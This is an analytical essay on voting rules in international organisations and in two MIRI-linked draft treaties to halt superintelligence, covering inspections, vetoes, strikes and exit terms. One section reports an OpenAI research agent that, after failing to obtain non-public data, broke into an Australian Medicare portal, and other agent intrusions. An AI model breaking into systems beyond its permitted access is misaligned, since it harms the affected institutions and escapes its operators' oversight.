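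States may also vote alike without being a bloc, because they read the evidence alike or want the same things. In the model in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, closer agreement among members makes majority voting workable in more situations, because a state that usually shares the majority's view risks less by giving up its veto.

### When a state gains by joining

A state has a reason to join if what it gains from the regime, minus the expected cost of adverse decisions, is worth more than staying out. In symbols, it joins if

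G − f × r × L > S.

G is the yearly gain from other states' compliance, f is the number of unjustified measures proposed against the state each year, r is the chance that each one passes, L is the loss if it does, and S is the yearly value of staying out. S can be large because an outsider may benefit from other states' restraint without accepting duties.

Suppose joining a regime is worth €100 million a year to each of two states, and staying out is worth €80 million. Each state expects to face one unjustified enforcement proposal every ten years, which would cost it €1 billion if adopted. One state has a seat on the council, which has 15 members and decides by majority, and it votes on its own case. The other has no seat, so 15 other governments judge it.

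| € million a year | Has a vote | No vote, judged alike | No vote, judged more harshly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each other voter backs an unjustified measure | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the measure passes | 3.1% | 5.0% | 50% |
| Expected cost of adverse decisions | 3.1 | 5.0 | 50 |
| Value of membership | 96.9 | 95.0 | 50 |
| Joins? | Yes | Yes | No |

The missing vote itself costs the state without a seat only €1.9 million a year, but the cost is far higher if voters treat an outsider more harshly than a colleague who may soon judge them. In that case, the state would join only if it received a side benefit B, such as aid or market access, worth more than €30 million a year. B would have to reach €46.9 million to leave it as well off as the voting state. In general, B must be at least f × L × (r without a vote − r with a vote).

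€46.9 million is probably a low estimate of what a vote is worth, because it leaves out a voting party's ability to support action against a rival, prevent action against a friend, or trade its vote for something else.

A right to leave can replace a side benefit. If the state can withdraw before a measure takes effect, and withdrawing costs it €200 million, that is the most it can lose on one decision. Its expected cost falls to €10 million a year, which makes membership worth €90 million, enough for the state to join. This is the insurance that Daßler and colleagues describe, but it reduces G for everyone else if a guilty state leaves.

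A stricter voting rule also protects the non-voting state, provided the voters judge separately. Even if each voter is as likely as not to back an unjustified measure, 15 voters would all back it only about three times in 100,000. If they vote as a bloc, requiring unanimity adds no protection.

Unanimity would also reduce the gains from membership. If G falls in proportion to the share of justified measures that pass, it drops from €100 million to about €21 million, and neither state joins. Buchanan and Tullock reach a similar conclusion in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. A person supports collective action only if the share of votes required lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, the risk of adverse decisions is too high, and above the upper limit, reaching agreement takes too much effort. A state that does well alone may find no rule acceptable.

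Caro-Burnett (2020), in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, uses a related condition to explain why most UN members accept a Security Council on which they rarely or never sit. In his model, states repeatedly decide whether to take an action that needs everyone's participation, and a state with no influence stays if it gains on average. For example, a state that gains 10 from each of six decisions and loses 5 from each of four others gains an average of 4 per decision.

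In Caro-Burnett's model, when some states founded the organisation and the rest find it easier to comply, the best voting rule often gives votes to only some states from each group. In an extension of the model, a state with no vote now may need the promise of more influence later. Caro-Burnett chose conditions to resemble the UN's creation, so the result shows that self-interested states could accept such a council, but not that the founders reasoned this way.

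### What founders have chosen

Blake and Payton tested several of these ideas on the founding rules of 266 organisations. They expected founders to want vetoes where vital interests are at stake, majority voting where a large membership would make vetoes unworkable, and weighted votes where an organisation needs particular states. Their results mostly supported these expectations.

- Among organisations that deal with neither security nor economics and have no major power among their founders, the predicted chance of unanimity is about 50 per cent with five founders, 25 per cent with 15, and close to zero above 40.
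- A focus on security raises the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points.
- Being a bank or fund raises the chance of weighted voting by 76 points, and being an organisation for a single commodity raises it by 30.
- A major power among the founders raises the chance of weighted voting by 8 points.

The pattern for banks fits the joining condition well. A lender needs rich members more than they need it, so they can demand more votes, as the voting weights at the IMF suggest. Such bargaining is on record from the 1970s, when bauxite producers founded an association. Australia, the only developed country among them, wanted unanimity, and the others agreed in order to get it to join.

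The wider data cannot show how often founders made such bargains. Founders chose the members, the tasks and the voting rule together, so a small membership might lead to unanimity, or a plan to decide by unanimity might keep the membership small. The data do not record refusals to join. Blake and Payton also lack the voting rules of 68 organisations, and economic bodies and those with major powers are underrepresented among these 68.

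Written voting rules can also be a poor guide to how a body makes decisions. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 organisations and found an abrupt and widespread rise in decisions by consensus. Waiting until nobody objects has many of the same drawbacks as requiring unanimity.

*Who performs better?* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) reports a survey in which about 1,000 delegates to 49 organisations rated their own organisation. According to Forethought, delegates rated organisations that decided by consensus lower at solving problems, as would be expected given the time and effort that consensus takes. Regional organisations and those with a habit of serious discussion were rated higher for both problem-solving and legitimacy. Organisations that gave access to groups other than states were rated as more legitimate, and those with an independent secretariat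 as better at solving problems.

These are opinions, and organisations that face hard problems may be both more likely to require consensus and less likely to solve those problems. The survey also asked only people whose governments had joined, so it missed any state that stayed away because it could not get a veto. The results therefore don't show that founders could drop consensus without deterring some states from joining.

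### Intelsat: a majority holder that needed partners

In 1964 the United States and other mostly Western countries founded Intelsat to run a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought, the United States could have built the system alone but gave up some control to get the publicity benefits of an international organisation. Most votes concerned budgets and contracts, not breaches, so Intelsat is better evidence about joining than about enforcement.

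Each country's share of the votes was based on its expected use of the system. The United States began with 61 per cent, western Europe had 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Australia and Japan had the remaining 8.5 per cent. Newcomers could receive at most 17 per cent between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion, so the United States would always keep just over half.

The United States had enough votes on Intelsat's committee to decide everything by simple majority. The committee therefore sought unanimity, and if that failed, 14 kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5 per cent, so the United States needed at least one European partner. If the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days, the additional share needed fell to 8.5 per cent for some decisions, including budgets, contracts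 and launches. Europe could therefore delay these decisions for two months but could not block them alone.

Britain also secured the right for European countries to vote separately. That made it easier for the United States to find one willing partner, but it let each European government set its own conditions for its support.

Permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. A major decision by the board of governors needed either two thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three governors, whatever their weight. The United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed three allies to block a decision under the second rule.

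The joining condition plausibly explains the first set of rules. Europe had no comparable satellites or rockets in 1964, so staying out was worth little and European governments accepted a weak position. The change in 1973 is harder to explain. The United States may have valued wider membership more, other countries' alternatives may have improved, or negotiators may have been correcting an arrangement they had always called temporary. A single rule change in one organisation is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

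### The seabed: a guaranteed seat was not enough

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. About 170 parties belong to it, but the United States does not. Its basic rules come from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose mining provisions most industrial countries rejected. A 1994 agreement rewrote those provisions. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, explains that the agreement's new voting rules were necessary to win wider acceptance for the regime.

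The Authority's Council has 36 seats. Four go to large consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, four to the biggest investors in seabed mining and four to exporters of the same minerals from mines on land. Each of these groups forms a chamber, and the developing states among the other 24 members form a fourth. If the Council cannot reach consensus, a decision of substance needs two thirds of the votes, and a majority of any chamber can block it. Three states in a chamber of four can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. Decisions on how to share the income from mining require consensus.

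If each member judged independently and backed a justified measure with probability 0.9, the chambers would stop only about 1 per cent of such measures. But the members of each chamber share interests, which is why the chambers exist. If each of the three small chambers voted as a bloc, with the same probability of 0.9, the Council would pass only 73 per cent of justified measures.

Bräuninger argues that the chambers are worth having when an issue divides states into lasting groups, because simple majority voting could make the regime ineffective. He compared the likely results with and without chambers from 1996 to 2002 and found that decisions made with chambers were more likely to be stable. His comparison rests on a model of how states would bargain, so it is evidence about the chambers' design more than about how they have worked in practice.

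The Council decides on mining applications by reverse majority. Once the Authority's legal and technical commission recommends an application, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the voters, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. Two of the four investor states can therefore block a rejection. Punishing a member is harder. States can vote to suspend a member of the Authority for gross and persistent violations only after a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea finds that it committed them.

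The 1994 agreement guarantees the United States a seat if it joins, but American critics said this was not enough. UNCLOS Debate's *US has permanent seat on ISA but not a veto* quotes the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, objecting that the United States could not stop a decision without help from others in its chamber, while other chambers could block rules that American companies needed. The objection involves both sides of Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off, since the United States could be outvoted on decisions it disliked and left without decisions it wanted. A national veto would have removed only the risk of being outvoted.

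Forethought oversimplifies when it writes that the United States wanted weighted voting and refused to join without it. The American government signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes, has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to defeat it. Opponents also objected to paying royalties to an international body and to giving it any authority over American companies. Better voting rules might have won over some opponents, but nobody can tell how many.

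Staying out was also unusually valuable for the United States. Governments join the Authority by joining the whole law of the sea convention, which confirms their rights to fish, drill and sail. For most of them that is a large side benefit, which helps to explain why they accept a Council on which they may seldom sit. The United States already claims most of those rights under customary international law. It has had its own seabed mining law since 1980, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under it, including for areas beyond national waters.

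## Voting rules in proposals for an international AI body

Unlike the International Seabed Authority, which can work without the United States, a treaty limiting frontier AI would need both the United States and China, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. Two draft treaties address this problem with almost opposite voting rules. Both come from people linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival.

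*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That November, MIRI's technical governance team published another version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The new version keeps most of the first draft's technical rules but replaces its voting system.

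Both drafts aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetical steps of a computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many. States must also move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared and monitored sites. The drafters call these numbers guesses. Both drafts apply the limits to every party and differ mainly in who enforces and changes them.

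### The book's treaty: fifteen seats and no veto

Under Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, all parties meet at least once a year in a conference where each has one vote. The conference sets policy and adopts the budget. It also elects ten members of the 15-seat Executive Council for two-year terms, with seats shared among the world's regions. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

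The council's membership resembles that of the UN Security Council, but no state has a veto. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority can approve a challenge inspection. If all 15 members attend, eight votes are enough, so the ten elected members could send inspectors into the United States or China even if all five permanent members objected. Appointing or recalling the agency's director-general takes a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, which the elected members could also supply alone.

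The five permanent members and one ally could still stop a vote by staying away. The council needs two thirds of its members for a quorum, and the other nine would be too few.

The book's treaty is less clear about how many votes an inspection needs when some council members are absent. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests eight votes whatever the attendance. But Article III counts only members present and voting when the council decides matters of substance. With ten members present, that could mean six votes, or fewer if some abstain. A government facing an inspection would argue that eight are required.

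Once the agency calls for an inspection, the state concerned has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Other parties may watch the site during that time and search people and vehicles leaving it. But under Article III, the council must seek consensus for 24 hours before it votes on substantive matters. If this applies to inspections, a suspected state with a seat on the council would have an extra day's warning, during which nobody has a right to search vehicles leaving the site.

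Neither article contains a recusal rule, so a council member can vote on an inspection of its own territory, though its one vote matters little under a simple majority. The state to be inspected is better protected by its say over the inspectors, since both it and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team. The agency keeps lists of approved inspectors to avoid an argument each time, but a state could cause delays by approving very few. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, although a majority of the council can change that limit.

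The council has less power over a permanent member after the inspection. It can recommend remedies for a breach, including sanctions, and according to the annotations on *Article XI Dispute Resolution* it may take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. In the Security Council, the permanent members can again use their vetoes. China could therefore block UN sanctions even if eight governments had established that it had hidden a data centre.

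### Changing the limits without amending the treaty

The book's treaty gives states without a council seat much more power over amendments than over technical limits. Under Article XIV, any party may propose an amendment, and the parties consider it if at least a third of them support doing so. It passes only if no party votes against it. If the council recommends the change, it takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Even a small state can therefore veto a new voting rule.

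A small state cannot veto a change to the FLOP limit. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the limit, the size of the chip clusters covered, or the boundaries of forbidden research. Any such change lapses after 30 days unless a majority of the council approves it. The drafters wanted technical staff to be able to act quickly. They admit that governments may hesitate to give experts so much power, and that experts may not trust governments to settle technical questions.

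A state that joins therefore also consents to later changes in the limit. The treaty might forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP when a parliament ratifies it, and runs above 10²³ a year later, without that parliament voting again. The drafters have a good reason to want this flexibility, because a fixed limit would soon be useless if algorithms improve as fast as they fear.

The council can also allow training runs above the limit for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Article IV requires a two-thirds vote for this, but Article III requires only a majority for all decisions except the appointment and recall of the director-general. A court would probably apply Article IV because it is more specific. Still, an actual treaty should not leave this to interpretation, since a company backed by one powerful government could win the eight votes needed for a majority more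 easily than the ten needed for two-thirds.

### The November agreement: two votes for everyone

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council on which only the United States and China have seats, at least initially. Council decisions require consensus, and either country can also veto a decision of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that carries out the agreement. The other parties accept the same limits but have no vote, and there is no conference of all the parties.

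The other parties can ask for an inspection, raise a dispute and suggest amendments, and the council may invite some of them to join its debates and see sensitive information. All parties can attend a review conference every three years, but the conference has no stated power to decide anything. Each party also sends a representative to the technical body's Research Controls division, the only permanent organ in which every party has a seat. The division decides what AI research the agreement forbids or restricts. The draft contains no voting rule for it, and the United States or China can veto its decisions.

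Only the council's members pay for the regular budget, on a scale they set. This removes one cost of joining for a poor country, though states without a vote still have to find, move and monitor their chips. It also ties votes to money more closely than the IMF does, since even the IMF's smallest contributor has some votes.

The United States and China might add other members to the council. Scher and colleagues expect them to consider countries with great power or particular leverage over AI, but leave the choice to negotiation. Changes to the governance structure require an amendment, which the council adopts by consensus, so both countries would have to agree to any new member. Each new member would also have a veto. If each member independently backed 90 per cent of justified inspections, the council would approve 81 per cent of them with two members and 59 per cent with five.

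### Why the drafters chose two states

The book's drafters wanted to show what a treaty could look like if world leaders recognised the danger. They included the five permanent members of the Security Council because the same states are the recognised nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the drafters think the NPT would probably have failed without those states. They also considered an agreement between the United States and China alone. It would need less trust in a central organisation, and the two could bring in other states later.

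Scher and colleagues adopt that alternative but bind the other states too. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to cover every country, but in their view only these two are essential. A small council also makes it easier to change the agreement quickly.

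The drafters expect most governments to join once they understand the risk. Members could buy AI chips and chipmaking equipment under supervision, while non-members normally could not, and members could impose sanctions on countries that refused to join. The drafters therefore encourage countries to join by making it worse to stay out, rather than by offering them a vote. This could work on a country that imports all its chips, but it gives a weaker reason to join to a country that other members depend on.

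The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Under Article VI of the November agreement, any sale of equipment for making AI chips, even between two parties or inside one country, needs the consensus of the council. If the Netherlands joined without a seat, either China or the United States could stop ASML from selling a machine to Germany. The council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips, which would directly affect South Korea's memory makers. Governments with this much to lose would have strong reasons to demand a seat, and enough leverage to get one.

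### Does the council resemble the nuclear agency's board?

Scher and colleagues claim that their two-member council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but the NPT has no such board. They evidently mean the Board of Governors of the IAEA, which was founded more than a decade before the treaty.

The council in the November agreement differs from the IAEA's Board on almost every point. The IAEA's full membership elects 22 of the Board's 35 members, and no state has a veto. The council's two members are unelected, and either can block any decision. Both bodies are designed to give seats to technically advanced states, but on the IAEA's Board the United States can lose a vote, as Russia and China did over Iran in September 2026.

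The same sentence appears in the annotations to the book's treaty, where it describes the 15-member council. Scher and colleagues probably kept it by mistake when they changed the council. It fits the 15-member council much better, because two thirds of that council is elected, close to the Board's 63 per cent, and both bodies usually decide by majority. Even so, the annotations cite the IAEA's rule about the most advanced member in each region as a precedent for the council's ten elected seats, although that rule governs the seats the outgoing Board fills, not the elected ones.

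Arms control between Washington and Moscow is a closer model for the November agreement. The proposal mentions the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and on strategic arms, under which each side checked the other's compliance. But those treaties let two rivals protect themselves from each other, and gave them no power over other countries' weapons. The November agreement uses the same structure to make decisions for the rest of the world.

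### Who approves a training run

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is legal under both drafts but large enough to need monitoring. Brazil has joined the agreement but has no council seat.

Under the book's treaty, Brazil reports the run in advance, hands over the training code and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the company may begin. The agency can extend its review as often as it likes, but Brazil can appeal excessive delays to the director-general or the council.

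Under Article IV of the November agreement, the company must also use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the data centre, and the run cannot start until they approve it in writing. Either country may refuse or demand changes. Under the book's treaty, by contrast, a run may go ahead if there is no response.

Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and does not limit their reasons for refusing. Brazil could raise a dispute, but it would go to the Executive Council, where the country that refused has a veto. This is a serious weakness, because American and Chinese companies would compete with the Brazilian company. A government could block the run for commercial reasons and say it did so for safety.

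The United States and China would also learn more than anyone else about the run, because the technical body in the November agreement must pass them everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. The book's agency, by contrast, keeps reports of declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives every party enough information to judge for itself. The November agreement bars inspectors from carrying data out of the facility and requires the technical body to guard against unauthorised disclosure, but neither rule keeps the company's methods from the two governments.

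New council members would not automatically gain the right to approve training runs, because Article IV gives that right to the United States and China by name. If India joined the council, it could veto an inspection but could not stop a training run in Brazil or anywhere else unless the council also amended Article IV.

The rule restrains both the United States and China, because each country's inspectors could stop the other's training runs. For rivals that suspect each other of cheating, this is a stronger guarantee than a council vote, which explains why the drafters named the two countries in the article.

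### Inspections and disputes between the two members

A challenge inspection under the November agreement needs the consent of both council members, wherever the site is. The United States and China can therefore each block an inspection on their own territory or an ally's. The state concerned does not have to recuse itself. If it did, its accuser would decide alone.

Both drafts cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for these inspections. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. The November agreement instead requires the council to vote for an inspection, and a single government could block it. The book's treaty also requires a vote to start an inspection, but one government could not block it alone.

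Scher and colleagues rely on other methods to check the two members. Declared data centres would have inspectors or monitoring equipment at all times, so they would not need challenge inspections. The United States and China would each run its own verification using satellites and other intelligence, and promise not to interfere with the other's. Whistleblowers could report violations and receive asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues argue that this gives each country the assurance it needs with the least loss of autonomy.

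These methods are weakest at finding out what happens inside a secret site. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, but say it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000. If American intelligence suspected a building in China, the agreement would let China refuse the inspection that could show whether the suspicion was correct.

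The council also decides disputes by consensus, so it cannot find the United States or China in breach unless the accused country agrees. A party that suspects a breach notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. (The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for clarification.) If the answer does not satisfy the accuser, the dispute goes to the council. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

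### Enforcement without a vote

Article XII of the November agreement lets any party take protective actions without the council's permission when there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres, and the target can be a party or a non-party.

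The article requires protective actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not use the threat as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

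The agreement requires two votes to inspect a building. It requires no vote before an attack, which the council reviews only afterwards. If the United States struck a Chinese data centre by mistake, the council could not find the strike unjustified without American consent. But the United States and China could together condemn an attack by France without French consent. Under the book's treaty, the council also reviews protective actions, but it decides by majority and reports to the conference of all parties.

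Scher and colleagues argue that states would act in their own defence whatever a treaty said, and that spelling out the consequences strengthens deterrence and helps to prevent abuse. This is a reasonable description of how great powers behave, but the article's legal basis is much weaker. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and most data centres are not involved in one. States disagree about how far the right covers attacks that have not yet happened. Members of an AI agreement also cannot sign away the rights of a country that never joined.

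The power to strike matters to the voting rules because it is the option left when the council is deadlocked. Either of the two members can veto an inspection, but a veto may make the other member more suspicious and more willing to use force. Fear of a strike could persuade a government to let inspectors in, but a veto could also turn a dispute about one building into a war.

### Amending the agreement and leaving it

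The November agreement gives the two council members, the United States and China, control over amendments as well as enforcement. They must send any proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, but it takes effect when the council reaches consensus. According to the annotations, amendments require "substantial support from the parties", but Article XIV requires the support of only the two council members. The consensus rule therefore protects the United States and China from amendments they oppose, but not the other parties.

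As in the book's treaty, the director-general can make emergency changes to the FLOP limit, the cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research. These changes take effect immediately but lapse after 30 days unless both council members approve them. It is unclear whether a member could use its general veto over the technical body to block a change before the 30 days are up, or whether the director-general could reissue a change that had lapsed.

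A state that objects to an amendment can leave, but it must give 12 months' notice and declare that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it has to send its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, it can't buy more of them from members and may still face protective actions. The book's treaty has nearly the same exit rules.

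This exit clause offers little of the insurance that Daßler and colleagues describe. A party that left over an unwelcome amendment would have to live under it for a year and then lose its AI industry. The drafters intend this because a country that could leave with its chips might start a race to superintelligence. They also suggest stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. The safety argument is sound on their assumptions, but the exit terms make lacking a vote a much greater disadvantage. Norway can refuse an EU law and keep most of its access to the single market, whereas a party to the November agreement cannot refuse an amendment without leaving and losing its AI industry.

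| Decision | Book's treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Majority of a 15-member council | Consent of the United States and China |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Agency staff; silence for 30 days counts as approval | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Run above 10²⁴ FLOP for an approved purpose | Two thirds of the council | Technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it |
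| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of the council | Consent of the United States and China |
| Amendment | No party objects | Consent of the United States and China |
| Budget | All parties pay | Council members pay |

### Other proposals

Some plans rely less on inspections and more on trade restrictions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or individual models, by checking whether their regulation met international standards. Other states could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to them.

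The plan's enforcement decision is whether to grant or withdraw a certificate. This would work much like a listing by the Financial Action Task Force, one of the plan's models. If the plan also copied the Task Force's voting rule, a group of members would decide certification by consensus. Poor countries could then make the same complaint they already make about the grey list, and the penalty would be heavier, because an uncertified country could lose both its export markets and its supply of chips.

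Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*, separates monitoring from enforcement. An International AI Agency would monitor national regulation, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. The plan also includes a joint project by the United States and its allies to train frontier models. An agency modelled on the IAEA could have an elected board, but the countries that make the chips could still cut off supply in practice. If they disagreed with the board, a state might not get chips even after a finding in its favour.

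*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that sets a limit on computing power, above which developers must pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. Institutes would make this decision instead of diplomats, though each institute still answers to the government that funds it. The question then becomes which institutes vote, not which states. A rule that lets any one institute order a pause would be far stricter than one that requires most of them to agree.

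In May 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, backed an international body led by the United States with China as a member. The United States could lead by holding a majority of the votes, as it did in Intelsat's early years, by holding a veto over the largest decisions, as it does at the IMF, or by only chairing meetings in which every member has one vote. China might accept an American chair, but it seems unlikely to accept an American majority in votes on inspecting Chinese data centres.

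### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Governments are still far from voting on enforcement against frontier AI developers. Finland and Norway issued a joint call on AI on 21 September 2026. Four days later, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A declaration followed in Paris on 9 November. None of these is a treaty in force, so no state yet has such a vote or is bound by one.

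Of the three, the dialogue is closest to what Scher and colleagues propose. They sketch six stages, beginning with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state and early research on verification. The second stage adds secure communication channels, a channel for incidents, and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries lead negotiations on binding limits only in the third stage, and the agreement with its two-member council takes effect in the fourth.

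Talks between two governments need no voting rule, since neither can outvote the other. But if the United States and China settle the limits and the inspection methods before anyone else joins, other states will receive a nearly finished text, much as Norway does with EU law. Scher and colleagues see bilateral arrangements as templates for wider ones. Countries that want a vote on enforcement would do better to ask for it while the two powers still need chips, equipment or political support from them.

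## Would restricted voting suit frontier AI: one suspected breach under four rules

A country can bargain for a vote on AI enforcement only if it has something the United States and China need, and few countries do. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places both countries far ahead of all others in AI development. American developers released 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers five, according to La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, which draws on Stanford's AI Index.

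Computing power is even more concentrated. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. An investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, cites an Epoch estimate that the United States received about 72 per cent of the new AI computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, at 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

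The chip supply gives a few other places leverage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and those chips need South Korean memory and Dutch lithography machines. Taiwan could hardly join a treaty, because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan, which has the most control over chip production, would then have duties but no vote, whatever voting rule the treaty used.

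Any rule also has to keep up with the technology. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and developers are getting more out of each chip. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If better methods accounted for all of that fall, a model that needs three times the drafts' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP today would fit under the limit in just under a year.

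### A breach in Australia that Australia did not notice

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

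The harm was small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to the company about the delay, and investigators will also examine why the government's systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

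OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

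Australia needed prompt notice to find the intruder, not a vote on a treaty council, and its government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents. A vote would matter afterwards, though the Medicare break-in might not breach either of MIRI's drafts, which restrict training and research. If Australia had joined the November agreement and believed an American company had broken it, Australia could complain to the council, but the council could not find a breach without American consent.

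### The suspected run and the four rules

In this hypothetical case, a treaty uses the limits in the MIRI drafts, so developers must report any training run above 10²² FLOP and may not go above 10²⁴. Inspectors find that 1,000 H100 chips have disappeared from the register, and that an undeclared building is drawing enough power to run them. The chips cost about $31 million at the price used in the drafts. They make up roughly one part in 17,000 of the world's AI computing capacity, so the inspectors could easily have missed their disappearance.

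Running at half their top speed, 1,000 H100s pass the reporting limit in under six hours and the absolute limit in about 23 days. Suppose the inspectors raise the alarm on day ten. They then have 13 days to get inside before the run crosses 10²⁴ FLOP. (With 10,000 chips the whole run would take little more than two days, and probably no voting rule would be fast enough.)

- **Two-state consensus:** the United States and China must both approve the inspection, as in the November agreement.
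- **Elected council:** eight of 15 members must approve, and the state concerned can vote if it has a seat, as in the book's treaty.
- **Host states:** a country votes only if its developers released at least five notable models in the previous year. On the 2025 figures, the voters are the United States, China and South Korea. They decide by majority, and the state concerned recuses itself.
- **Standing order:** the inspectorate orders the state to open the site within 24 hours. The order stands unless eight members of an elected council of 15 reject it within 12 hours, and the state concerned cannot vote.

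Neither draft contains the host-state rule or the standing order, but existing bodies use parts of both.

### If the building is in Brazil

Suppose first that the building is in Brazil, which has joined the treaty but has no vote under any of the four rules.

Under two-state consensus, Brazil's position depends on relations between two other governments. Either can block the inspection, perhaps because it wants a favour from Brazil on something unrelated. If both agree, inspectors could be inside within a week, even after a formal complaint that gives Brazil five days to answer. But the draft sets no deadline for the council's vote, so a member that doesn't want to be seen refusing can keep asking for more evidence. To persuade its main rival, each government has to show it what its own intelligence services know. Both governments then receive whatever the inspectors learn about the Brazilian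 company. Brazil would probably obey and stay, because leaving takes a year and would mean losing its larger chip clusters. The greater risk is that countries like the Netherlands see this happen and decide not to join.

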